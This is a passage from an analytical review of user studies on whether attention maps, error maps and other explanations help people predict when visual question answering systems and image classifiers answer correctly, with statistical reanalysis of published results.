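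A newer experiment gives some reason to doubt that people hold firm expectations about what AI should find easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI system to generate diagrams, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output on either easier or harder tasks. People used the system less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use, though, and people may have noticed a surprising failure without acting on it.

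A display is probably more likely to help people learn a system's weak areas if they can easily recognise those areas. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people received French recordings with machine translations into English. For each of 16 passages, they chose which sentences to send to a professional translator so that a separate program could answer a question about the passage. They lost points for each request and for missing a harmful error. People got better at spotting incomplete or unnatural sentences and errors caused by unclear sound. They had most trouble with errors tied to the topic. The system was much weaker on sport than on science, and people knew that every passage was about one or the other, but Han and colleagues suspect that they often didn't recognise which. In a VQA experiment,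 by contrast, people can recognise a counting question from the words "How many".

Han and colleagues also compared two static displays with no display, with 15 people per condition. A transcript of what the system had heard raised the average score slightly, from 46.9 to 49.8 points. Highlighting errors in the translation raised the share of questions answered correctly from 65% to 70% but lowered the score to 38.5, because people sent off nearly anything highlighted. They reacted to the highlighting without learning when the system needed help. These highlights marked errors directly, unlike an attention map.

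The accuracy of the display matters as well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tracks how people learned to predict an AI's outputs over 20 training trials with feedback, using explanations of varying correctness. With fully correct explanations, people did clearly better than chance by the seventh trial. With explanations that were 85%, 70% or 55% correct, no group did detectably better than guessing. The study tested output prediction and doesn't directly test competence ranking, but it gives a reason to doubt that people would learn much from maps that only partly reflect how a system works.

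Developers who have measured a system's accuracy by type of question can also tell users what they found. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), some participants read short descriptions of how an AI behaves on particular kinds of cases. They learned when to override the AI faster than participants without descriptions on two of the three tasks, classifying reviews and classifying birds. They were also more accurate from the start on birds and satellite images, while the others needed time to notice how the AI tended to fail.

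## Predicting right and wrong answers case by case

Someone who has learned that a VQA system counts badly still has to decide whether to believe its count of the zebras in a particular photograph. Two studies tested whether explanations help with such decisions, and their results seem to conflict. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation and found no significant benefit from any of them. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people better at predicting a system's failures. This experiment was separate from the ranking study, which Alipour also led.

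Participants in both studies received outcome feedback, meaning they learned after a prediction whether the system was right or what it had answered. If the fourth premise is true, explanations must add something to what people learn from this feedback alone.

### What feedback teaches

Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 crowd workers and assigned each worker one of seven questions, such as "What room is this?" or "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 pictures. The first 50 pictures were for training, and workers in the feedback conditions saw the outcome and their running score right after each prediction. The other 50 were a test without feedback, and workers earned a bonus in proportion to their score.

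| | Success prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction every time | 58.29% (always "right") | 31.43% (the system's usual answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

The gain in output prediction is good evidence that people learned something about the system. Workers with feedback scored about 20 points higher than they would have by always guessing the usual answer to each question, so they must have learned more than which answer the system favours. The researchers took the usual answers from the training data, and a different fixed answer might have scored somewhat higher on the test pictures. Workers who got "What time is it?" learned that the system gives answers like "daytime" rather than clock times. Those who got "How many people are there?" realised that it doesn't count carefully and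 goes by the rough layout of the scene.

The gain of 13.09 points in success prediction is harder to interpret, because the paper gives the system's accuracy only as an average over seven questions, 58.29%. If the system was right on 90% of the pictures for three questions and 34% for the other four, its average would also be 58%. Workers could then average 76%, as high as the workers with feedback scored, by learning only whether the system was usually right on their own question and making the same prediction for every picture. They would not need to tell a good answer from a bad answer to the same question. Comparing workers' scores on each question with the system's accuracy on it would show how much of the gain came from this strategy.

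Untrained people also have a response bias that feedback could correct. In a separate experiment in *It Takes Two to Tango*, 88 people who knew almost nothing about the system judged 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions. The system was right on 61.52% of the pairs. People predicted success on 75.46% of them, and 59.88% of their predictions were correct, so they did slightly worse than someone who always says "right". If $p$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of "right" predictions and $a$ the share of correct predictions, then

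$$s = pH + (1-p)F, \qquad a = pH + (1-p)(1-F)$$

The hit rate works out to $H = 0.79$ and the false-alarm rate to $F = 0.70$. As a group, these people had a $d'$ of about 0.27 and a $c$ of about −0.66, meaning they could barely tell successes from failures and leaned strongly towards predicting "right".

They also expected the system to do well on questions with numerical answers, although VQA systems of the time were poor at counting. At least some untrained people therefore seem to assume that such a system counts well. This is relevant to the ranking study, where participants might have guessed from common sense that counting was the system's weak point.

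### Explanations on top of feedback

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three displays. The first was a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. The second combined an attention map over the picture with highlighting on the words of the question. The third was a Grad-CAM map for the system's top answer.

They also varied when people saw the display. Some workers saw it in both training and the test, some only in training, and some only in the test. The first two groups also got feedback during training, and the third did not. None of the displays made a significant difference to either kind of prediction in any group, so explanations didn't measurably help people, whether or not they got feedback.

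The researchers had tried the tasks themselves and found it "easy to 'overfit' to the explanations and hallucinate patterns". To overfit is to mistake a coincidence in a few examples for a rule. This is easy to do with a heat map because the heat can vary in many ways. It can be central or off to one side, compact or scattered, on a face or on the background. Suppose a viewer tracks 20 such features, each present in half of the 50 training pictures and none related to success. There is about a 60% chance that, for at least one feature, the system's success rate will differ by 28 points or more between the pictures that have it and those that don't. A viewer who treats that feature as a rule will predict no better in the test.

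One worker who had both feedback and explanations concluded that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly" ("she" is Vicki, the researchers' name for the system). That is a sound lesson about attention maps, but it doesn't tell the viewer how to use them. The displays may have contained little that people could use. A simple cut-off on the system's confidence in its top answer correctly predicted whether it would succeed only 60% of the time. In the system that Ray and colleagues studied, the maps matched human attention about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong.

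The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, though. The preprint describes two workers per question in each condition, which makes 14 people per condition, and the later paper, with 280 workers, can't have had many more. Fourteen people produce 700 test predictions. Even if these were all independent, two conditions with scores near 76% would have to differ by about 4.5 points to be significantly different. The paper instead cites overlapping 95% confidence intervals, which is a stricter test because the intervals would overlap until the difference passed six points. An explanation that added three or four points, about a quarter of what feedback achieved, could have gone undetected. The results show no sign of such a benefit, however, and the preprint reports that people with explanations did slightly worse at output prediction.

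The preprint also describes a version of output prediction that made the system's habits easy to see. Workers trained on montages of 4 to 16 pictures that had all received the same answer from the system. During training, they guessed the answer correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for workers who trained on single pictures. But in the test, which used single pictures for everyone, the montage group scored 41.6% and the other group 51.1%. The researchers suggest that the montage group focused on what the pictures had in common and missed patterns in individual images. With only 14 people in that group, the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a display can make a training task easier without teaching people more, so how well people do while looking at an explanation is a poor measure of what they have learned.

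### A study in which explanations helped with failures

Alipour and colleagues ran six groups of 15 people. The system had the same 2017 design as SVQA, the weaker system in the ranking study. In each trial, participants saw a picture and a question, predicted whether the system would answer correctly and rated their confidence. They then saw the correct answer and the system's top five answers with their probabilities. Except in the control group, participants also saw an explanation before predicting and rated how helpful it was. Participants completed as many trials as they could in each one-hour session.

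| Group | Explanation | Trials | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 4,124 | 275 |
| Spatial attention | Attention map | 1,826 | 122 |
| Active attention | Attention map that people could redraw | 1,021 | 68 |
| Semantic | Boxes around objects, a diagram of their relations, and text | 1,261 | 84 |
| Object attention | Map that picks out whole objects | 1,435 | 96 |
| All | All of these | 846 | 56 |

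In a study by Alipour and colleagues, the groups with explanations made more accurate predictions overall (p = 0.0001). The improvement came from questions the system got wrong (p < 0.0001). On questions it got right, the groups with explanations were less accurate than the control group, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). People who saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others. In interviews, some said there was too much information, or that the explanations contradicted one another.

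The groups with explanations alternated between five trials with an explanation and five without, so each person's explained predictions can be compared with their own unexplained ones. This removes differences between people, such as general skill at the task. The paper reports that accuracy grew in the explained blocks and infers that users had built a better mental model of the system. It doesn't give the size of the difference between the two kinds of block or a significance test for it. The inference is also doubtful, because knowledge of the system should help in the unexplained blocks too. If people predict better only while an explanation is on the screen, they may be using what it shows about that particular case. Comparing the unexplained blocks with the control group's predictions after the same number of trials would measure knowledge of the system, but the paper doesn't report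 this comparison.

### Why the results might differ

The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, a worker saw the same question 100 times, so the system's habits were easy to learn from feedback and explanations could add little. Alipour and colleagues drew their trials from 3,969 pairs of pictures and questions, and people rarely saw two similar cases in a row. They also left out all yes-no and counting questions, to focus on less obvious answers. This removed the cases where people learn most easily from feedback, such as "Is it raining?". Explanations could well be more useful when people can't easily generalise from feedback.

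Some of the explanations also contained information that didn't come from the system. The boxes, relation diagrams and text all drew on descriptions that human annotators had written for an existing dataset. The software used the system's attention weights to choose among these descriptions, for instance by keeping the five boxes with the most attention. The object-attention maps came from a separate image-processing network, while the system used its original network to answer the questions. So even if these maps helped people, that can't show that people learned from what the answering system had relied on.

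Control participants also got more practice, completing 275 trials on average, while those who saw every explanation completed 56. More feedback should make people better at predicting, so this difference could hide some of the benefit of explanations. But feedback also teaches people how often the system is right. If it was right more often than not, control participants may have learned to say "right" more often. That would have made them more accurate on the system's successes and less accurate on its failures, which is how they differed from the other groups. The paper doesn't report how often the system was right. In the early trials, before practice could have differed much, the groups with explanations were ahead on both successes and failures. This is the study's best sign that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though the paper reports no statistical test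 of it.

Finally, the p-values probably overstate the evidence, as they may in the ranking study. The researchers' chi-squared test treats the 10,513 predictions as independent, but they came from only 90 people. A standard correction divides the number of predictions $n$ by a factor that depends on the average number per person, $m$, and on the share of the variance that lies between people, $\rho$:

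$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is about 117. If $\rho$ were 0.05, the 10,513 predictions would carry as much information as about 1,500 independent ones. A difference between two groups with an uncorrected p-value of 0.0001 would then have a corrected p-value of about 0.14. The result for failures may still be significant after this correction, because "p < 0.0001" could mean a p-value far below 0.0001, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

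### Better discrimination or more doubt?

A group that catches more of a system's errors may only have become more inclined to predict "wrong". Ruling this out requires the hit and false-alarm rates for each group, and preferably for each person. Alipour and colleagues plot accuracy separately for successes and failures but don't calculate discrimination or response bias.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports the necessary rates for a similar experiment. The researchers asked 631 people to predict which of two labels, for example "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier called ResNet-50 had given to a photograph. Each person did this about 150 times without feedback. One of the two labels was always correct, so anyone who knew which one was in effect predicting whether the classifier had been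 right. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on two thirds of them.

A control group of 76 people saw only the photograph and the labels. Another 66 also saw four example pictures, two for each label, and salience maps for all five pictures. A computer model of a learner had selected the examples as likely to lead people to the classifier's own choice. Overall accuracy was 49.83% in the control group and 55.04% in the group with explanations. The gain came entirely from the classifier's errors, of which the control group caught 32.54% and the other group 43.98%. The group averages yield the following values:

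| | "Right" on successes ($H$) | "Right" on failures ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 67.5% | 0.60 | −0.75 |
| Examples and maps | 78.9% | 56.0% | 0.65 | −0.48 |

The explanations hardly changed how well people could tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, but they made people much less inclined to predict "right". (Values from group averages are approximate, because people within a group differ.) This shift raised the overall score only because the classifier was usually wrong. If people had behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the control group would have scored 80% and the group with explanations 75%. On the same assumption, the explanations would have lowered scores for any classifier that was right on more than about 64% of the pictures.

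The salience maps by themselves show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues compared all the conditions with maps to all those without, and report that maps made people better at predicting the classifier when it was wrong and worse when it was right. Their coefficients mean that maps cut the odds of people predicting the correct label by about 35% when the classifier was wrong and by about 43% when it was right. People with maps doubted the classifier more in both cases, and if anything more when it was right. This is striking because each map was drawn for the label the classifier had chosen, and with only two labels to choose between, heat on the flagpole could reveal that label.

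Yang and colleagues interpret their results as a reduction in "belief projection", the tendency to assume that the classifier recognizes images as we do. As evidence, they show that people without maps expected the classifier to succeed on categories they knew, and that maps weakened this expectation whether or not it was correct in a given case. Learning that a classifier doesn't recognize images as people do is useful, especially for users who trust it too much. But a written warning that the classifier was wrong on two pictures in three might have been just as useful.

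Alipour and colleagues' results resemble these, with better predictions on failures and somewhat worse ones on successes. A shift towards saying "wrong" could therefore plausibly explain much of their gain too, though the early trials leave room for other explanations. The overall improvement doesn't rule out such a shift, because a change in bias can also produce one. To determine the cause, the researchers would need to publish how often each person said "right" on successes and on failures, with the same number of trials for everyone and the system's base rate in each group.

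The helpfulness ratings in Alipour and colleagues' study give another reason for doubt. After explanations they had rated as helpful, people predicted more accurately when the system was right but less accurately when it was wrong. The paper presents the correlation as evidence that explanations work, while noting that the highly rated ones became misleading when the system failed. But the same pattern would appear if people simply said "right" more often after an explanation that looked good to them. That would help them tell right answers from wrong ones only if good-looking explanations accompanied right answers more often than wrong ones, and the paper doesn't report whether they did.

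*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which tested more capable systems, does report both kinds of mistake. People judged whether the answers of vision-language models were right without seeing the picture, as a blind user would have to. Everyone read the model's written explanation, and some also saw a quality score. The score combined two measures: the share of the explanation's visual details that a second model, GPT-4o by default, could confirm in the picture, and how strongly the explanation supported the chosen answer over the alternatives. Each condition had 30 participants for each of two datasets.

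On one of these datasets, the combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 points compared with the explanation alone. People believed wrong answers less often, by 15.4 points, and doubted right answers less often, by 5.3 points, so a general shift toward trust or doubt can't explain the gain. He and colleagues excluded "unsure" responses, so some of the gain may come from people declining to judge the hardest cases. Random scores didn't produce the same benefit, which suggests that people weren't just paying more attention because there was a number on the screen.

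The score seems to have helped because it tracked whether the model was correct. People did about equally well when He and colleagues showed the same numbers under a different name, such as a general "AI confidence". Across the different kinds of score, a closer match to the model's actual accuracy led to better judgements and accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. All the comparison groups read written explanations, so the study doesn't test whether an explanation is better than none.

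## How people infer success from a salience map

The scores that He and colleagues showed people were useful because they tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A salience map can help in the same way only if some feature of it differs between right and wrong answers and people attend to that feature. Most viewers seem to use relevance, expecting a right answer when the highlighted area covers the part of the picture they would look at themselves. This is sensible, since a system that ignores a truck is unlikely to identify what kind of truck it is, but it helps people predict success only if the map misses the relevant part more often when the system is wrong.

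### Relevant maps with wrong answers

Ray and colleagues scored relevance as the Spearman correlation between the system's attention and recorded human attention for the same picture and question. The average was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, so judging by relevance gives people almost no help in telling them apart. Consistent with this, people in the user study correctly predicted whether the system would succeed 57.18% of the time without a map and 56.87% of the time with an attention map.

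Bayes' rule shows what a relevant map is worth to such a viewer:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{relevant}) = \frac{P(\text{relevant}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{relevant}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(\text{relevant}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

A system that is right 60% of the time could have either of two hypothetical sets of salience maps. In both sets, 80% of the successes come with a relevant map, but the share of failures that come with one differs.

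| Failures with a relevant map | Chance of success after a relevant map | Chance of success after an irrelevant map | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 61% | 58% | 60% |
| 40% | 75% | 33% | 72% |

In the first set, success is more likely than failure whatever the map looks like, so the best policy is to say "right" every time. This scores 60%, which a viewer could get without any map. A viewer who says "right" after relevant maps and "wrong" after irrelevant ones scores only 57%, because in 100 cases they catch about 9 failures but doubt 12 successes. In the second set, the same viewer catches 24 failures and still doubts 12 successes. Whether it is wise to judge by relevance therefore depends almost entirely on how often failures come with relevant maps, which a viewer can't learn from a single map.

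Nearly equal averages don't quite prove that the maps are useless. If every success scored 0.32, while half the failures scored 0 and the other half 0.62, successes would average 0.32 and failures 0.31, yet a viewer who took both low and high scores as signs of failure would predict every outcome correctly. But people don't read maps that way, and a viewer who thinks more relevance is better would get no help from such maps.

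### Newer models and tidier maps

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2021. Zhang and colleagues found, using questions about written text, that these models attend to the right place about as strongly when they answer wrongly as when they answer correctly. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the map's appearance also depends on which layer it comes from. In the models it studied, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the picture, while the deeper layers concentrate on the region that contains the evidence, whether or not the answer is right. When the researchers highlighted that region and asked again, accuracy improved in all four model families they tried. A designer who wants a convincing display will probably choose the deeper layers, whose maps will look relevant in nearly every case, including the failures.

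Viewers might also go by how tidy a map looks, expecting the system to be right when the map shows one compact patch of heat and wrong when it shows scattered specks. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between tidiness and correctness in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The paper measured how widely the attention spread over the image and how many separate patches it formed. Across 3,090 cases, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, using these measures to tell a right answer from a wrong one worked about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

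In one of their examples, a model was asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?" Its attention formed a single concentrated patch, but it answered "no" about a dog that was wearing one. The attended regions still mattered for accuracy, which fell by 8 points in one model and 11 in another when the most-attended 30% of the image was masked. Mann and colleagues measured the shape of the attention, not whether it fell on the right object. Their result is therefore evidence against judging a model by how concentrated its attention is, but provides little evidence about judging it by whether it attends to the right object.

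Viewers have to read the map correctly before they can apply either standard, and two people may disagree about whether a blurred patch of heat covers the dog or the sofa behind it. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) isolates this step by asking people to judge whether a map faithfully captures a given object. It studies how the map's own properties and the designer's visual choices affect those judgements. Some of the differences between explanation methods in user studies may therefore come from how the maps are drawn, possibly including Grad-CAM's lead in Kares and colleagues' comparison.

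### Error maps

Since relevant attention doesn't guarantee a right answer, Ray and colleagues added a second display that marks the regions where the system is prone to err. They build an error map in four steps:

1. They run the VQA system on questions with known answers and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. They train a second network to predict these failures.
3. When a new picture and question arrive, the second network computes a score for failure, and Grad-CAM finds the image regions that push this score up. The calculation is the one for an ordinary Grad-CAM map, with the failure score in place of the score for an answer.
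4. They colour those regions and show the result together with the attention map.

A demonstration page, *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, explains how to read an attention map together with an error map. In one example, the attention map highlights the orange juice, but the system answers "no". The page tells viewers to expect a failure if the error map strongly marks the same regions as the attention map. If the error map marks nothing, or only regions that the system hardly attended to, the answer is mostly right.

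In the user study, people who saw error maps correctly predicted whether the system would succeed 60.00% or 60.13% of the time, depending on the attention map shown with them. People who saw no explanation were right 57.18% of the time. According to the abstract, however, the new explanations help users understand the model's correctness better than the baselines "by an expected 30%", a figure the paper never derives. It is safer to describe the improvement as about three percentage points, because the relative gain from 57.18% to 60.13% is 5%, or 41% when counting only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing.

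It is also doubtful that the map itself produced those three points. The second network predicts failures with about 70% accuracy. If it did equally well on the cases in the user study, someone who saw only its prediction in words ("this answer is probably wrong") and always followed it would have scored about 70%, ten points more than the people who studied the maps. The map may even work mainly as a clumsy way to convey that prediction, since viewers can expect success whenever no error region appears. To find out whether the location of the error regions helps viewers, the researchers would have to compare error maps with the prediction alone, or with error maps with the coloured regions moved to random places.

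The name "error map" also overstates what the method shows. Grad-CAM shows what drives the second network's prediction, which may not be what causes the first network to fail. Suppose the VQA system often fails on crowded street scenes because it reads signs badly. The second network could learn to predict failure from the crowds, and the error map would then highlight the pedestrians. The warning would be sound, but a viewer could wrongly conclude that the system has trouble with people. One way to check would be to alter the marked region and see whether the VQA system's answer improves.

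### Scoring a map without asking people

User studies are slow, so Ray and colleagues proposed a measure of helpfulness that stands in for the viewer. It assumes that people expect success when a map is relevant, and then tests whether relevance is higher on the system's right answers than on its wrong ones. The test is a z-test, which in its usual form divides the difference between two averages by the margin of error of that difference:

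$$z = \frac{\bar r_{\text{right}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{right}}^2/n_{\text{right}} + s_{\text{wrong}}^2/n_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average relevance, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of cases. This is the right comparison, because a map that is relevant on every case scores zero however good it looks. But $z$ grows with the number of cases as well as with the difference. If the standard deviation is 0.2 and there are 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong answers, a difference of 0.01 gives a highly significant $z$ of 3.5. Yet someone shown one success and one failure, who picked the case with the higher relevance, would find the success only 51% of the time. The measure can rank maps tested on the same cases, but a significant value doesn't mean that a person could use the map.

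According to the paper, the helpfulness measures correlate at more than 0.97 with how well users predicted the system's correctness. But the study compared only a few kinds of display, and with so few data points a high correlation can arise by chance. The scores for two of the maps are also swapped between two of the paper's tables, so it is unclear which map did better.

The maps that scored highest on the measure were ones the researchers had "gamed". A developer could do this with a failure predictor by showing heat on the relevant object when the predictor expects success and somewhere else when it expects failure. People would predict the system's success better with such maps, and would be right to rely on them, but the maps would no longer show what the system had attended to. Conversely, a map drawn directly from a model's attention can be unhelpful, as Ray and colleagues' system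 shows.

### Comparing the system's map with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) gives a fuller account of how people use a map to predict a classifier's choice. It starts from belief projection, as in the earlier experiment with barns and flagpoles. Without an explanation, people expect the classifier to choose as they would. According to the theory, when people see a map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift their expectation towards the label whose imagined map looks more like the real one.

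The theory puts this in the form of Bayes' rule. The prior is what people expect for a picture $x$ before they see a map. The likelihood of seeing map $e$ if the classifier chose label $c$ falls off exponentially as the map becomes less similar to the map that people would draw for that label, $e^P_c$:

$$p(e\mid c,x) = \lambda\exp\big[-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(e,e^P_c))\big]$$

Similarity here is the cosine between the two maps, which is 1 when the heat has the same pattern and 0 when the maps don't overlap. The one free parameter, $\lambda$, sets how strongly people react to a mismatch. With two possible labels, the true one $t$ and a false one $f$, the formula reduces to a simple statement about odds:

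$$\frac{P(t\mid e,x)}{P(f\mid e,x)} = \frac{P(t\mid x)}{P(f\mid x)}\times \exp\big[\lambda\,(\mathrm{sim}(e,e^P_t)-\mathrm{sim}(e,e^P_f))\big]$$

Suppose people give the true label a 73% chance before they see the map, and $\lambda$ is 5. If the map has a similarity of 0.5 to their drawing for the true label and 0.8 to their drawing for the false one, they lower that chance to 38%. If both similarities are 0.8, it stays at 73%. The dump truck is an example of the second case, because most people would circle the same truck to justify "dump truck" or "pickup". The map fits both labels equally well, so viewers' expectations don't change.

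To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which the ResNet-50 classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. As in the barn-and-flagpole experiment, people chose between two labels for each photograph. A group of 41 people saw no explanation, and the researchers used their answers as the prior. Another 46 saw a salience map. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people drew the regions they considered important for the true label or for the false one. The researchers preregistered six hypotheses and their analyses, and the data supported all six. The researchers departed from the plan once, by loosening the rule for excluding careless drawings, and report that the stricter rule gives the same conclusions.

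People without a map expected the classifier to be right on 73% of the photographs, though it was right on only 34%. The paper's regression coefficients give the following averages, from which one can estimate discrimination and response bias:

| | "Right" on successes | "Right" on failures | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 86% | 67% | 0.64 | −0.76 |
| Map | 83% | 53% | 0.88 | −0.51 |

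The maps helped people catch the classifier's errors. People did three points worse on its successes, but that drop is within the margin of error. This is a better result than in the barn-and-flagpole experiment, where almost all of the improvement came from people saying "wrong" more often. People became readier to expect mistakes here too, but they may also have got better at telling mistakes from successes. The evidence for that is suggestive at most, because the rise of 0.24 in $d'$ has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, judging by the regression's standard errors. The effect of the maps also varied a lot between photographs, and on 33 of the 89, people with a map predicted the classifier's choice less well than people without one.

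Across photographs, how often people matched the classifier's choice had a correlation of 0.86 with how often the theory's model predicted they would. This analysis was not planned in advance, and the correlation overstates how well the theory predicts these reactions, because the model starts from the answers people gave without a map. Those answers alone separate the photographs that people find easy to predict from the ones they find hard.

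The better test compares the full model with a version that ignores the map, and the full model's mean squared error was 0.014 lower. Maps changed people's accuracy by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, which implies that the version without maps had an error of about 0.035. Comparing real and imagined maps therefore removes about two fifths of the error, which reduces the typical miss on a photograph from 19 points to 15. That is a useful improvement for a model with one free parameter. Some of the remaining error must be noise, because each group had fewer than 50 people. The full model also beat two altered versions, but one was a weak comparison because it assumed that people don't steadily favour a label more as the map comes to resemble their own drawing for it, which few would have believed beforehand.

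### When the place of the heat gives the answer away

The theory may also explain why maps helped in this experiment and not in Ray and colleagues' study. In one of Yang and colleagues' trials, people without a map tended to guess that the classifier had answered "toaster", while those who saw the map realised that it had answered "quill". A toaster and a quill occupy different parts of a photograph, so people can infer the classifier's answer from where the heat is on the map. In this two-label task, anyone who knew the classifier's answer usually also knew whether it was right.

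Someone using a VQA system can already see the answer, so they need the map only to judge whether the answer is correct. The map can help only if its heat would fall elsewhere when the answer is wrong. For example, if someone asks about the colour of the cap on Selvaraju and colleagues' fire hydrant and the heat is on the hydrant's body, they have good reason to doubt the answer. But many questions offer no such clue. If the question is what kind of truck is shown, the heat should be on the truck whatever kind it is, and if the question is how many zebras there are, the heat should be on all of them whatever number the system gives.

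This may explain some of the evidence that attention does track correctness. *Mind's Eye* found that attention on the correct option was associated with right answers, but its models were choosing among shapes printed in the picture. Attending to a shape is closely related to choosing it, as with the toaster and the quill. We can infer little from this about questions whose possible answers all concern the same object.

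The theory also fits Alipour and colleagues' prediction study, where highly rated explanations were associated with more accurate predictions when the AI succeeded and less accurate ones when it failed. People presumably gave high ratings to maps that looked like the ones they would have drawn, and according to the theory, such maps lead them to expect success.

### Information that people don't extract

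So far the problem seems to be the first premise, because maps for right and wrong answers are too similar in the qualities people look for. But the maps might differ in ways people miss. If so, better training or a better display could help people see those differences.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict whether the VQA system would answer correctly, and also built automatic predictors for the same task.

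| What the predictor used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "right") | 58.29% |
| Confidence in the top answer, with a cut-off | 60% |
| Probabilities of the top five answers | 61.43% |
| Features of the question and the picture | 65% |
| Features of the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| Probabilities of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

A predictor given the words of the question and a standard image network's description of the picture scored 65%. A predictor given the words and the Grad-CAM map in place of that description scored 73.14%, so the map must carry information about success. But people who saw the same kind of map predicted no better than people who didn't.

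The predictors learned from two thirds of the dataset's validation questions, or about 80,000 cases, while each person had 50 practice pictures. The predictors' scores therefore don't show that people overlooked something obvious. A network can find a weak pattern in 80,000 maps, for instance that answers about colour tend to be wrong when the heat sits low and to the left, but nobody could pick that up from 50. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against comparing the machines' abilities with people's, and say they report the machine scores only for perspective. People who got feedback and no explanation did slightly better than the map-based predictor, although each person dealt with only one question.

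The network may also have received information that viewers couldn't see. In Grad-CAM, a map's values depend on how strongly the answer's score responds to the image features, so some maps have much larger values than others. Displays usually rescale each map so that its hottest region is red, which hides these differences. The paper doesn't say whether the maps were rescaled before the network received them. If they weren't, these differences could account for some of the eight points.

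The probabilities of all 1,000 answers, which are not a salience map, predicted success best. They scored 20 points higher than the top five probabilities, and leaving out the unlikely answers can hardly explain that gap by itself. The full list also shows which answer each probability belongs to, while the top five values probably don't. A predictor given the full list can therefore learn how often the system is wrong when it answers "2" or "white". The bar chart in the human study also left out the answers.

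Mann and colleagues report a similar ordering for newer models. A classifier trained on a few summary measures of attention distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 52% to 55% accuracy. A more elaborate classifier, trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model, picked the right answer from a pair about 73% of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations at a single layer reached 96%, but only 74% on one of the other two models. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness, but it is spread over many layers in combinations that a viewer of one averaged heat map can't see. Other parts of the network contain considerably more.

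If that holds for other models, training people to read maps more closely will help little, and it makes more sense to analyse the maps with a classifier and show people the results. Two experiments would help settle this for any given display. One would train a predictor on exactly the coloured images that people see, to establish how much a perfect reader could learn from them. The other would train the predictor on only 50 of those images, to establish how much anyone could reasonably learn in a session.

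## Whether the lesson transfers to cases shown without a map

A user deciding whether to hand a task to a system has no map to consult, because the system hasn't produced an answer yet. If earlier maps taught the user anything about the system's competence, that knowledge must help with new cases that have no map. Testing people without maps also prevents them from inferring the answer from where the heat lies, as they could with the toaster and the quill.

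Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no detectable benefit for workers who saw maps only in training, and Alipour and colleagues didn't compare results from their explanation-free blocks with the control group's. Other researchers have designed experiments specifically to test what people retain.

### Forecasting from twelve examples

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph. The classifier used VGG16, a 2014 network design, and could give a photograph any of 20 labels. Each person made 14 predictions, and for each one could study 12 example pictures that the network represented similarly to the new photograph. The classifier had correctly detected the animal in six of the examples, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three.

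The researchers varied two displays in a 2-by-2 design, so one group saw both, one saw neither, and the other two saw one each. The first display was a map next to each example, produced by layer-wise relevance propagation. The second was a bar chart of the classifier's ten highest scores, with the threshold for each label marked. Nobody saw a map or scores for the photograph on which they had to forecast the classifier's output.

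People who had seen maps got 60.7% of their forecasts right, compared with 55.1% for people who hadn't (p = 0.045). That difference is about 0.8 more correct forecasts per person, or 40 pence in bonus pay. The bar charts made no significant difference (p = 0.169), either alone or in combination with maps. Neither display changed how confident people were.

The p-value concerns whether the result would hold for other people, not for other photographs. The researchers chose photographs with middling scores. In their pilots, people found photographs near the threshold almost unpredictable and those with high scores easy, so maps may help less with either kind.

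### What the percentages hide

A score of 60.7% is better than a coin toss but less impressive given the mix of photographs. The classifier correctly detected the animal in six of the 14 photographs, missed it in four, and reported one that wasn't there in the other four. Because it reported an animal in ten photographs, someone who forecast "detected" every time would have scored 71.4%, well above both groups. Someone who expected the classifier to be wrong every time would have scored 57.1%, slightly above the people without maps.

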